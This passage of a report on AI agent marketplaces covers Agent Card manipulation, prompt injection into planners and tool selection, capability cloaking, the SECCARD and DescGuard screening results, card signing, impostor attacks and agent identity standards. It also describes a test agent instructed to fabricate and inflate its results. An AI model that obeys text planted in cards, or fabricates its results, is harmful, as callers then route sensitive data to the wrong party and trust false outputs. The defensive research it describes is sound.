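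The errors probably aren't independent. If all three agents fail on exactly the same invoices, such as the blurred photographs, the chain is right 85% of the time. In the worst case, they never fail on the same invoice, and the chain is right only 55% of the time. Mittal suggests planning around this lower limit because a caller can calculate it without knowing how the errors overlap. These figures assume that nobody catches a mistake along the way. If a check after each step fixed half the errors, each step would be right 92.5% of the time and the chain about 79%, again assuming independence.

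### How well the lemons model fits

Mittal's argument is analytical and includes no measurements of a real agent market. In the paper's simulation, reliable providers disappear as predicted, but Mittal chose every provider's reliability and didn't use any language models. The simulation can show that the mathematics behaves as intended, but not that any actual registry is getting worse.

The model also assumes that providers know how good they are, which the experiments on self-assessment give reason to doubt. Akerlof found that trade continues when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about individual cars. A firm does know whether it paid for a better model and careful testing, so it may know enough for the argument to hold. But a penalty for bluffing won't deter a provider that sincerely overrates its agent, at least until it incurs losses. Such a provider needs information about its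 own results. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave models a summary of their past performance, the average prediction rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%.

Buyers may not behave as the lemons model assumes either. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people chose between doing a task themselves and delegating it to one of several AI systems of hidden quality. They used the systems too little when few were bad and too much when many were bad. Buyers in the model lower their offers as quality falls, but these participants adjusted too weakly. Software callers might do better or worse, but if they adjust as weakly, bad providers could keep their prices up for longer than the model predicts.

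Ordinary business arrangements weaken the problem considerably. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as ways markets cope with hidden quality. A bookkeeping firm with a yearly contract has a customer to lose, and the contract may require it to pay for mistakes. Under Mittal's rough formula for the value of repeat business, about a one-in-nine chance of getting caught each month is enough to outweigh the gain from overclaiming if a provider values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's. The threat of losing repeat business works only if the provider has to keep its name, because one that can return under a new name loses little when a customer catches it.

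So the lemons model fits best where strangers find each other through an open registry, the jobs are small and one-off, and the caller can't easily check the result. Some results can be only partly checked. The manufacturing company can look at each duplicate the invoice agent flags, but it can find the ones the agent missed only by redoing the job. Most agents today probably work for companies that already know their operators, so the model is better read as a warning about open agent markets than as a description of current business.

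Good newcomers would find such a market particularly hard. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs (2025)* notes that new agents have little public record and that benchmark scores are a limited guide to real work. A careful new provider may therefore have to accept an average provider's price until it has done enough jobs to prove itself. In the example above, it would lose money on each of those jobs.

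## How card text sways the choice of agent, and how well it can be screened

Cards can mislead by accident, but a publisher can also deliberately write card text to win work its agent should not get. The purchasing agent's model reads the candidates' cards and picks one before any provider has done any work, so it has little evidence beyond what unfamiliar providers have written about themselves. If it picks badly, the company's invoices, with its suppliers' bank details, go to the wrong firm before anyone has seen a result.

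A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's agent card as one stream of text, so it can follow a description in the card as if it were an instruction. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat the point where card text enters the context window as a security boundary.

An agent's card can do harm even if the caller never uses that agent. Some systems have a planner, a model that splits a job into parts and assigns each part to an agent. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) rewrote only one agent's description in such a system. They tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. The most damaging rewrite cut the share of tasks the system completed from 84% to 37%. A rewrite could do harm even when the planner assigned that agent nothing, because it changed how the planner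 divided the job and instructed the other agents, which then carried out the bad plan.

### Ten kinds of manipulation

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card manipulations into ten kinds, which they group by purpose: swaying selection, misstating abilities and avoiding detection.

A publisher can sway the choice of agent by putting instructions to the caller's model in the card, or by boasting with unsupported accuracy figures and flattering comparisons. The publisher can also include text that asks the screening software to approve the card.

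The simplest way to misstate an agent's abilities is to advertise a skill that it lacks or that does something other than what the card describes. A publisher can also list several skills that look harmless separately but together allow more than a caller would accept. For instance, an invoice agent that can edit supplier records and schedule payments could send a payment to a new bank account. A card may also list a skill unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency trading for a weather assistant.

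The other four kinds help a card get past checks. A publisher can swap letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, hide a problem passage in long harmless text, or give a web address that leads somewhere unexpected. Missing or contradictory fields can also leave a check inconclusive.

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. The taxonomy counts phrases like "industry-leading" as a sign of ranking manipulation, yet many honest firms write that way. Yu and colleagues sampled 32,000 agent descriptions from three public marketplaces and had a language model classify their contents. At least 23% included something beyond what the agent does, takes in, returns and needs to run. The extra material ranged from unlimited claims of ability to remarks aimed at the planner, so a manipulative description doesn't stand out much from the others.

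### How far wording moves the choice

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), researchers had an agent choose between a skill package and a copy whose description they had reworded. On average, it chose the reworded copy 77.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if presentation made no difference. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found a much larger effect for some edits to tool descriptions, which made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool up to ten times as much as the original.

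A small test on Agent Cards supports the same conclusion. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) duplicated the card of an air-ticket agent and gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book flights. When the researchers pasted the description into one copy three times, the models chose that copy 89.6% of the time, although the repetition added no information. The models chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, and the more positive of two similar descriptions 84% of the time. The repetition result is more worrying, because a negative description can be a sensible reason to avoid an agent.

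Wording can also make a model choose a planted tool over genuine ones that suit the task. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used two libraries, one with 199 genuine tools and one with 9,650. For each request, a search step picked five tools and a model chose one of them. With the smaller library, GPT-4o always chose a suitable tool. The researchers then added one malicious tool, whose description they had tuned on a different model because they assumed an attacker couldn't see the target model. GPT-4o then chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time with the smaller library and 85.1% of the time with the larger one.

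Cruder attempts did much worse. A blunt instruction to pick the planted tool succeeded only 4.1% of the time with the smaller library, and the best earlier method succeeded 37.3% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them chose the malicious tool at least 70% of the time. But all eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily the same text would mislead a current model.

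### False credentials in a simulated market

Some newer models have resisted plain lies about quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses added invented awards and certifications to their descriptions. The researchers compared the payments these businesses received with and without the false claims, on a scale with a maximum of three.

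Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to any of the tactics. Payments from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed fairly stable, typically below 1.0, although fake emergency system messages had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to sway, and the false credentials worked particularly well on the last two.

The assistants in this market could question a business before paying, which may have reduced the effect of the invented awards. A caller that chooses from cards alone has no answers to weigh against such claims.

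Every model, even the resistant ones, strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. According to Bansal and colleagues, this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest restaurant might therefore have gained more by replying faster than by claiming a fake award.

### List order and field names

The order in which tools are listed can affect a model's choice as much as what the listings say. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models from 2026 on sets of tools that did the same job, changing one field at a time and rotating the order. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, each model picked the first one listed 92% to 100% of the time. This makes the flight-booking results harder to interpret, because Qiao and colleagues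 don't mention rotating the cards when they describe their method.

Li, Qiao and Gao separated the effect of wording from the effect of position with a conditional logit model. An edit with coefficient β multiplies the odds of choosing the tool by e^β if the tool's position stays the same. When GPT-5.4 mini was asked to send an email, explaining the tool's inputs in its description had a β of 1.37, making the odds about four times as high. Naming the address field "to" instead of "recipient_id" had a β of 4.13, making them about 62 times as high.

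Across all the tasks and models, fuller descriptions clearly increased selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly reduced it in none. But changes to input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. An earlier study, *BiasBusters* (2025), found that descriptions were the main cue. In its tests, scrambling the description of the most popular tool shifted about 42% of Gemini's choices.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because the requests contained email addresses and "recipient_id" suggests that the tool takes an account number. Real requirements also affected the choice. When a request called for copying in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second. Li, Qiao and Gao ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, so models that reason before choosing may be less sensitive to presentation.

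### Near-copies and cloaked agents

The best-known results for A2A itself come from *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), and one of them is less alarming than it sounds. To test card spoofing, the researchers mixed one genuine card with about ten near-copies, each with one small change, such as a look-alike letter or a different version number. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 4, failed to pick the genuine card about 82% of the time on average.

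Picking at random would have failed about 90% of the time. In a smaller version with three copies, the failure rate was 76%, compared with 75% for random picking. So the models had trouble telling the original from the copies, but there is no sign that they favored the copies. Most of these mistakes would still have sent work to the real agent rather than an attacker, because only one of the nine alterations the researchers describe changes the agent's address. Digital signatures are a better way to identify the original than reading the cards more carefully.

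The benchmark's other card-related attack is capability cloaking, in which the card lists harmless skills while the software behind it does something else. The researchers placed one cloaked agent in systems for travel, healthcare and finance, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The systems never detected it, and their scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

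The cloaked agent had instructions to make up its results, inflate every number at least a hundredfold and label the output as fabricated. But its card looked normal, so screening the card text would not have exposed it. Someone would have had to examine what the agent did.

### How SECCARD screens a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening tool, SECCARD, that checks cards before the caller's model uses them. It first checks the format and discards any document that lacks one of the eight required fields.

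A set of fixed rules then checks the card for warning signs. The software converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones and searches for signs such as orders addressed to a model, unsupported performance claims, suspicious web addresses and hidden characters. It also compares the vocabulary of the skills with that of the agent's description to find skills that seem out of place. Each sign adds points to a score. A card with fewer than 3 points is rated benign, one with 3 to 7 suspicious, and one with 8 or more malicious. This layer contains no language model, so a card's wording can't persuade it, but it also can't interpret what a sentence means.

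For that, SECCARD uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads the parts of the card that could influence selection, marked off as untrusted text, and returns one of the same three verdicts. It has no tools, memory or continuing conversation, so a card that manipulates it can give the caller a wrong verdict but can't make the judge send data or start a task. The caller's own policy determines what happens next. A cautious company might automatically admit cards judged benign and have an employee look at the rest.

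### Results on altered and invented cards

The published tests compare nine models as judges. In one test, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). An altered card counted as caught only if the judge called it malicious rather than suspicious.

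The share of cards caught depends heavily on which model is the judge. On 260 cards that the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent, it ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Large models also missed some. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57% of the invented cards that used boasting to improve their ranking, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Such cards are probably the hardest kind to define, let alone detect, because so much ordinary marketing resembles them.

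### Results on real cards

Attacks written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than what publishers actually do, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also ran the judges on the 310 cards from their web search. The two annotators had labelled 282 of these benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description said, amid ordinary sales copy, that the agent should be the top recommendation. SECCARD's fixed rules rated this card only suspicious, while the judge layer rated it malicious.

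GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 untrustworthy cards (89%) and 14 of the 282 benign ones (5%), so 64% of its 39 flags were correct. A caller that rejected every flagged card would have turned away 14 legitimate providers.

Other judges made different trade-offs:

| Judge | Untrustworthy cards flagged (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of flags that were right | Invented attack cards caught |
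|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every untrustworthy card, but it also flagged almost half of the benign ones, which would make it useless for automatic decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed five untrustworthy cards and raised only two false alarms.

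The share of correct flags also depends on how common bad cards are. Suppose one card in 100 were untrustworthy and GPT-5.5 kept the same error rates. Out of 10,000 cards, it would correctly flag about 89 and wrongly flag about 490, so about 15% of its flags would be right. A registry that automatically rejected flagged cards would mostly reject those of honest publishers.

The error rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 26% of the benign cards in the field test, but only 5% of the 60 originals in the alteration test, which the researchers had drawn at random from the same cards. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. Mistral Nemo's results are also hard to explain, because it was the worst judge on the invented cards yet flagged 27 of the 28 real ones. A company that wants to use such a judge should measure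 its false alarms on cards like those it expects to receive.

The labels also describe only a card's text, so a "benign" card may belong to a useless or dishonest agent. Only one of the 310 cards was malicious, so the field test mostly measures how well dubious advertising can be recognized and provides very little evidence about catching deliberate attacks in the wild.

These tests also didn't measure how much harm screening prevents. The researchers counted correct verdicts, but they didn't run a caller with and without SECCARD to see how often it chose the wrong agent. A caller might never choose some of the agents whose cards SECCARD missed, but it might choose one of them many times.

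A determined publisher could also rewrite a card until it passes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave to future research the question of adversaries who adapt their cards over time. Shi and colleagues' results give some reason to worry, although they tested different defences. One of these, a detector that looked for stretches of unnatural text, missed 86% of the malicious descriptions that a language model had written.

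### Cutting the card down to structured facts

A caller can avoid much of this judging by showing its model less of the card. Yu and colleagues' tool, DescGuard, reduces a description to what the agent does, what it accepts, what it returns and what conditions it needs. It removes unlimited claims of ability and advice about how to plan the job or use other agents. In their tests, this restored task success to close to its original level. DescGuard doesn't have to decide whether a publisher is dishonest, so an honest firm with a promotional description has the text trimmed instead of being rejected.

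However, DescGuard keeps false claims that are in the right format. For example, it would keep "Finds re-numbered duplicates" even if that were untrue, because the phrase is a plain statement of what an agent does.

Structured fields can also influence a model, as the experiment with "to" and "recipient_id" showed, so it is safer for ordinary software to apply the hard requirements before any model is involved. The purchasing agent's software could drop every provider that doesn't accept photographs or that uses a login method the company doesn't support. This would probably remove few providers, because Agent Cards contain few such facts. The software can at least shuffle the remaining candidates and wait for all the offers before the model chooses, so that no provider always benefits from its position or speed.

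### Approved lists

With an approved list, someone at the company decides in advance which providers the purchasing agent may consider, and cards from other providers never reach its model. A manufacturer that needs the same invoice work every month might need only three approved bookkeeping firms. For routine work, an approved list is probably the best first defence, since it costs little and doesn't depend on a model recognizing manipulation.

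A short list may also help the model choose well. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

The main drawback of an approved list is that the company gives up open discovery. Good new providers already struggle to prove themselves, and the list shuts them out until an employee reviews them. A company with an unusual, one-off task may find no provider on its list that can do it.

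A list is also only as good as the review behind it. Yu and colleagues note that Google Cloud's and AWS's marketplaces review agents before publishing them, but that no criterion rules out descriptions that claim broad coverage or high reliability. The company's list limits how bad the choice can be, but if the purchasing agent's model chooses among three approved firms by reading their cards, the firm with the most persuasive card still has an advantage.

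Shi and colleagues also note that the publisher of an MCP tool can change its description after a user has approved it. An attacker who breaks into an approved firm's website can replace the firm's card and, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn, inherit the trust the firm has earned. The company can reduce this risk by approving a particular version of each card and holding any change for review. Screening works much better here than on the open web because there are few cards to check. If 20 approved firms each made one harmless edit to their cards in a month, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about one false alarm, which an employee could settle by reading the card.

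## Proving who an agent is

An approved list works only if the purchasing agent can tell the approved firm from somebody using its name. The agent can check the web certificate on the provider's server and the signature on the provider's card. The provider checks the caller's login credential.

### What each check proves

The *web certificate* proves control of a domain. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent runs at ledger.example. When the purchasing agent connects, the server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that confirms who controls a domain. The A2A Project requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that callers check the certificate. But an impostor could register ledger-billing.example and get an equally valid certificate for it, because the authority usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The certificate also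 identifies only the server at the other end of the connection, so if the purchasing agent downloads the firm's card from a registry, the certificate identifies the registry rather than the firm.

The *card signature* proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text. It is a string computed from the card and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature is part of the card, so it still works after a registry has copied the card. However, it doesn't show who owns the key or whether the firm meant to publish that text. Red Hat points out that an attacker who compromises a firm's build system could insert an altered card into a genuine agent. In Red Hat's design, the agent's deployment process would then sign the altered card.

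The *login credential* proves which caller is making a request. A2A leaves this to ordinary web security, so the purchasing agent obtains a credential in advance and sends it in the headers of every request. The simplest kind is an API key, a fixed secret string. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, advise against these keys for agents because they tend to stay valid for a long time and anyone who copies one can use it. It is safer for the caller to prove that it holds a private key without sending the key. In mutual TLS, for instance, both sides present certificates when they connect. However, many companies route traffic through gateways that end one encrypted connection and start another, so the firm's agent may see only the gateway's identity unless the caller also signs each request.

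Kasselman and colleagues also say that an agent's language model must never have access to its credentials, because manipulative text could get the model to reveal them. Even with this protection, if a malicious card misleads the purchasing agent into making a harmful request, the agent's software will still log in with the company's genuine credential. The recipient can tell from the login whose software sent the request, but not whether anyone at the company wanted it.

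### How a firm signs its card

Here is a shortened version of the invoice agent's card before signing:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Assistant",
  "description": "Checks supplier invoices.",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false }
}
```

The A2A Project's procedure has these steps:

1. **Remove the signature field.** If the card already has a "signatures" field, the firm's software leaves it out, because a signature can't cover itself.
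2. **Put the rest in canonical form.** The same JSON content can have many layouts, and one extra space would change the signature. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, therefore fixes a single layout, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. The card above becomes `{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Checks supplier invoices.","name":"Invoice Assistant"}`.
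3. **Sign.** The software writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key, in a field called "jku". The software signs the header and the canonical text together and adds the result to the card.
4. **Publish the public key.** The firm puts the key at that address or gives it to callers some other way.
5. **Verify.** The caller's software gets the public key, repeats the first two steps on the card it received, and checks the signature against the result.

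If anyone has changed a single character of the agent's description or address, verification fails.

Signature verification can also fail on a genuine card, because the canonical form is easy to get wrong. A2A leaves out some fields that have default values, but it keeps an optional field like `"streaming": false` if the publisher wrote it explicitly. The specification's verification steps omit this exception and just call for removing properties with default values. A developer who followed them literally would delete the field, get different text from what was signed, and reject the card. Ghumare notes that the Python and JavaScript toolkits for A2A include functions for this, which are safer than writing the procedure from scratch.

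The signature field first appeared in version 0.3, and version 1.0 set the signing procedure, but signing is still optional for providers. A caller should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. AG2's *Card Signing*, a page from the manual of a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and verification as separate features that developers have to turn on, so they may turn on only one or neither. The bookkeeping firm could therefore sign its card without any caller ever checking the signature.

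Optional signing also lets an attacker who can't forge the firm's signature get around the check by changing the card and deleting the signature field. A caller that accepts unsigned cards would then treat the altered card as an ordinary unsigned one. The manufacturing company can prevent this by recording which providers sign their cards and refusing unsigned cards from them.

Firms also need to replace keys from time to time. A card can carry several signatures, so a firm can sign with both its old and new keys while callers switch over. A2A forbids callers to use expired or revoked keys, but its signing rules don't define how a caller learns that a firm has revoked one.

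### How an impostor can pass the signature check

Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where the agent accepts work. A signature doesn't necessarily prevent this. The impostor can create a new key pair, put the public key on its own website, add that web address to the header and sign the altered card. The purchasing agent's software reads the header, downloads the impostor's key and finds the signature valid. The card still names the bookkeeping firm, but the company's invoices would go to the impostor.

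The check shows only that whoever signed the card controls the key at the address the card gives. The purchasing agent needs a reason from outside the card to trust that key.

In Ghumare's Python example, the developer supplies the function that finds the key, and the security of the check depends on which keys this function accepts. It will accept the impostor's key if it downloads from whatever address the card gives, but not if it accepts only keys from ledger.example, a domain the company already knows. Even then, someone who breaks into the firm's web server might be able to replace both the card and the key file.

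Saving the firm's public key in advance protects against this too, as long as the firm keeps its private key somewhere else. The finance department could get the public key when it signs the contract. It would need to update its copy whenever the firm changed keys, which is manageable for three bookkeeping firms but not for thousands of providers.

Red Hat's design puts a chain of certificates inside the signature, so the caller doesn't have to download a key. An impostor could also make up a chain, so the verifier checks it against a *trust bundle*, a set of certificate issuers it already accepts.

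### Who can vouch for a key

A company with too many agents to check by hand needs somebody else to vouch for them. Five ways of doing this were available or under development in late 2026:

| Method | Who vouches | For what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise identity provider | The company's own login system | Agents registered there | Established commercial products |
| SPIFFE workload identity | Whoever runs the trust domain | A running program | Widely deployed, but its use for signing Agent Cards is experimental |
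| AGNTCY's Agent Badge | The badge's issuer | An agent and its card | In use in AGNTCY's identity service |
| Client ID Metadata Document | Whoever controls a web address | A caller | Working-group draft, last revised in July |
| Selectively disclosed card | A registry | An agent and parts of its card | Individual draft, replaced by a successor |

The first two work best inside one organization. An *enterprise identity provider*, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, is the system that already manages employees' logins. AGNTCY connects its identity service to these products so that each agent gets its own registration and credentials. If one agent's credentials leak, the company can withdraw them without affecting the other agents.

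This is much less convenient between companies. AGNTCY explains that somebody has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and manage it. If the manufacturing company had three agents that each dealt with 20 suppliers, it would need 60 registrations.

*SPIFFE* is a standard for giving each running program, or workload, an identity that other programs can verify. A program called SPIRE checks where and how the workload is running, then issues it a short-lived certificate. In Kagenti, Red Hat's project for managing agents on the Kubernetes platform, the deployment process uses this certificate's key to sign the Agent Card. Kagenti then checks that the workload serving the card runs under the expected account. If it doesn't, Kagenti logs a warning or, if the company chooses stricter enforcement, marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the agent's traffic.

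Kagenti's check would stop another program in the firm's data center from serving a copy of the invoice agent's card. But the manufacturing company would have to accept the firm's trust bundle before it could verify the same certificate. Red Hat is also exploring a second signature, made when the firm builds its software, to catch cards altered before deployment. As of May 2026, the second signature was still a plan, and Kagenti's card signing was not part of a supported Red Hat product.

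### Vouching between companies

AGNTCY's *Agent Badge* is meant to work between organizations with no earlier relationship. It is a verifiable credential (a signed statement in a standard format) that contains the entire Agent Card, the issuer's name and a start date. AGNTCY publishes the badge where others can look it up and check it, so the manufacturing company could confirm who issued the bookkeeping firm's badge without contacting the firm.

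AGNTCY allows organizations to issue their own identities, so an impostor might have a badge that verifies correctly. According to AGNTCY, a valid badge establishes where a card came from, and whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. A badge from an issuer that a company doesn't know is therefore not much better than a signature from an unknown key.

The bookkeeping firm also has to identify the company's agent. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes that a caller use a web address as its identifier. The firm's authorization server fetches a file from that address. The file describes the caller and can include its public keys, so neither company has to register the agent beforehand. The firm learns that the caller belongs to whoever controls the address, but it still has to know that the address is on its customer's domain.

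This proposal is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to AGNTCY, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules of July 2026 already recommend the proposal for callers that have not registered in advance, so it may be widely used before it becomes a standard.

The *selectively disclosed card* combines a signed card with proof that the agent presenting it holds the right key. In *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a registry signs the card, which includes the agent's public key. To use the card, the agent signs a fresh message that names the intended recipient, and the recipient rejects messages more than five minutes old. Someone who copied the bookkeeping firm's card couldn't sign this message without the firm's private key. A2A's card signing has no equivalent step.

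The registry can also replace parts of the card with hashes, short codes computed from each part and a random number. To reveal a part, the agent sends it with its random number, and the caller recomputes the hash to check that nobody has altered the part. The agent can therefore show different parts to different callers. In the worked example, though, the skills list is a single part, so the firm could not reveal "flag duplicates" and hide "pay suppliers" on the same card. The registry would have to issue a second card with a shorter list.

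Nandakumar and Jennings also want to prevent different callers from working out that they have dealt with the same agent. It's hard to see how this would work, because the card always shows the agent's name and a stable identifier. The draft doesn't cover how registries operate, and callers must already trust the registry that signed the card. By September 2026, Nandakumar and Jennings had replaced the draft with a successor, which was still their own proposal rather than an IETF group's work.

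Schemes like these, meant for parties that don't already know each other, add little for the invoice job, because the company can get the firm's key when the two sign a contract. They would matter more for an agent that hires unfamiliar providers every day, though the agent's owner would still need to choose which issuers to accept.

### Standards work in late 2026

No settled standard for agent identity existed in late 2026, but two standards bodies were working on the problem. One of them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was at the planning stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper asked for comments by 2 April on questions such as how to identify and audit agents and how to limit the damage from manipulative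 text. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session announcement, reports more than 600 formal responses and plans for a demonstration project.

The IETF was further along. Its working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, and continued it under a new name. The draft treats an agent as a kind of workload and combines existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. Reusing these standards seems sensible because companies already run systems built on them and engineers know many of their weaknesses.

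*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Once the receiving system trusts the platform's issuer, the platform can create agents without registering each one. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from Huawei, also applied workload identity to agents, but it expired on 1 September.

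A separate IETF group is working on how agents find each other. Its charter, in *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers protecting discovery information from tampering but excludes identity management and methods for evaluating trust. A caller that uses a future discovery standard correctly could therefore still need one of the other methods to decide whether to believe what it found.

### When the agent changes but its name doesn't

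If the bookkeeping firm switches its agent to a cheaper language model, the agent's domain, signing key and card can all stay the same, so every identity check still passes. This is the right result if the manufacturing company wants to know whom to hold responsible, because the same firm still runs the agent. But the company can't tell from these checks whether the results of an earlier trial of the agent still apply.

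A change to the agent's prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives the model, can matter just as much. If someone added a line telling the agent to treat every invoice number as a separate bill, it might stop finding duplicates that had been given new numbers. The firm might not think of this edit as releasing a new agent.

The identity proposals mostly leave the operator to decide when an altered agent counts as new. In Kagenti, an agent's SPIFFE identifier comes from the account it runs under, so it can stay the same when the model changes. Nandakumar and Jennings require a registry to keep the same identifier for the "same logical agent", but they don't define the phrase. Carleton's draft forbids platforms to reassign an identifier, so a new agent can't take over a retired agent's name and reputation, but the operator still decides whether an altered agent is new.

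Kasselman and colleagues offer a partial solution in which a system can check an agent's software, configuration and the environment it runs in before issuing or renewing its credential. If the system finds an unapproved change, it could refuse to renew the credential or record the change in the new one. Because these credentials are short-lived, the check would happen often.

However, the draft doesn't require any particular check, and some changes are hard to detect. If the bookkeeping firm rents its model from another company, that company might update the model without changing its name, and the firm's software and settings would look the same. The firm may also own the system that issues the credential, in which case the customer is relying on the firm to check itself.

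The firm could instead publish a second identifier that changes with the agent's configuration, such as a hash of its model name, prompt and list of tools. Customers could use the first identifier to see who is responsible and the second to see which version they had tested. But an outsider couldn't confirm that the hash matched the running agent. A firm that edited its prompt every week would also produce 52 hashes a year, and most of those edits might not affect the work. A contract that requires notice of model changes and major prompt changes would probably be more useful to the manufacturing company.

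A domain can also change owners. If the firm lets ledger.example lapse, a stranger can register it, get a valid certificate and publish a card under the firm's old name. The stranger could also publish new keys there, and any method that relies only on control of the domain would accept those keys. Parecki and Smith's proposal has this weakness, and slides from an IETF meeting list security guidance on changes to a caller's metadata as a planned addition. If the manufacturing company had saved the firm's public key, it would notice the stranger, because the stranger doesn't have the matching private key.

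If a competitor buys the firm, including its domain and keys, these checks will all still pass. The manufacturing company would have to learn from a letter or a news report that the firm handling its suppliers' bank details has a new owner.

### A signed card with a false skill

Now suppose that nobody has changed the card or impersonated the agent. The purchasing agent connects to ledger.example and finds a valid certificate. The signature on the card matches the key that the finance department received with the contract, and an issuer the company trusts has put the same card in a badge. The card says that the agent finds "bills a supplier has sent twice, including re-numbered ones", but the agent has never caught a re-numbered bill.

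According to AG2, an attacker could add false capabilities to an unsigned card. A signature prevents outsiders from doing this, but the firm that signs the card can still make the same false claims.

A registry's signature doesn't necessarily show that an agent has the skills it lists, either. Nandakumar and Jennings say the registry verifies an agent's identity and its "authorization to claim" those skills. A registry could do this by confirming that an employee of the firm had approved the list, without testing the agent on a single invoice.

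The signature is still useful in a dispute because it makes it hard for the firm to deny publishing the claim. The company should save its own dated copy of the card, since neither the card nor its signature has to include a date. An Agent Badge includes a start date, and a selectively disclosed card has an issue date and an expiry date. If somebody noticed that a re-numbered bill had been paid twice, the company could use these records to show what the firm had promised at the time of the second payment.

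## Testing whether an agent can do what it claims

The manufacturing company needs evidence from outside the card to find out whether the bookkeeping firm's agent catches re-numbered bills. It can give the agent test tasks, rely on an attestation (a signed statement by a third party, such as a test result), or look at records of the agent's past work.

| Evidence | Who pays | What it can show | How a provider can game it |
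|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's own test tasks | The caller, in fees and staff time | How the agent does on work like the caller's | Spot the tests and take more care over them |
| An attestation | The evaluator or the provider, with many callers sharing the benefit | How the agent did on the evaluator's tests | Pay a friendly evaluator, or train on the test |
| Records of past work | Earlier customers, who took the risk | How those customers say it went | Invent customers, or start again under a new name |

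The company's own tests are probably the best choice for a monthly job with three candidate firms, but testing for a one-off job worth 50 cents would cost more than the work.

### How many test tasks are enough

Suppose the company mixes 59 duplicate bills from its past records with ordinary invoices, and the agent finds all 59. The company can then say with 95% confidence that the agent finds at least 95% of such duplicates.

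An agent that finds exactly 95% of duplicates has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, chance of finding all 59, and any worse agent has a smaller chance. So an agent below 95% would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. With 58 duplicates, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high to meet the standard.

The same method works for other targets. To support a claim of reliability *r*, the company needs the smallest number of tasks *n* for which *r*ⁿ is at most 0.05:

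| Claim | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable | 29 |
| At least 95% reliable | 59 |
| At least 99% reliable | 299 |
| At least 99.9% reliable | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate the company can accept gives the approximate number of tasks, which is 60 for 5% and 300 for 1%.

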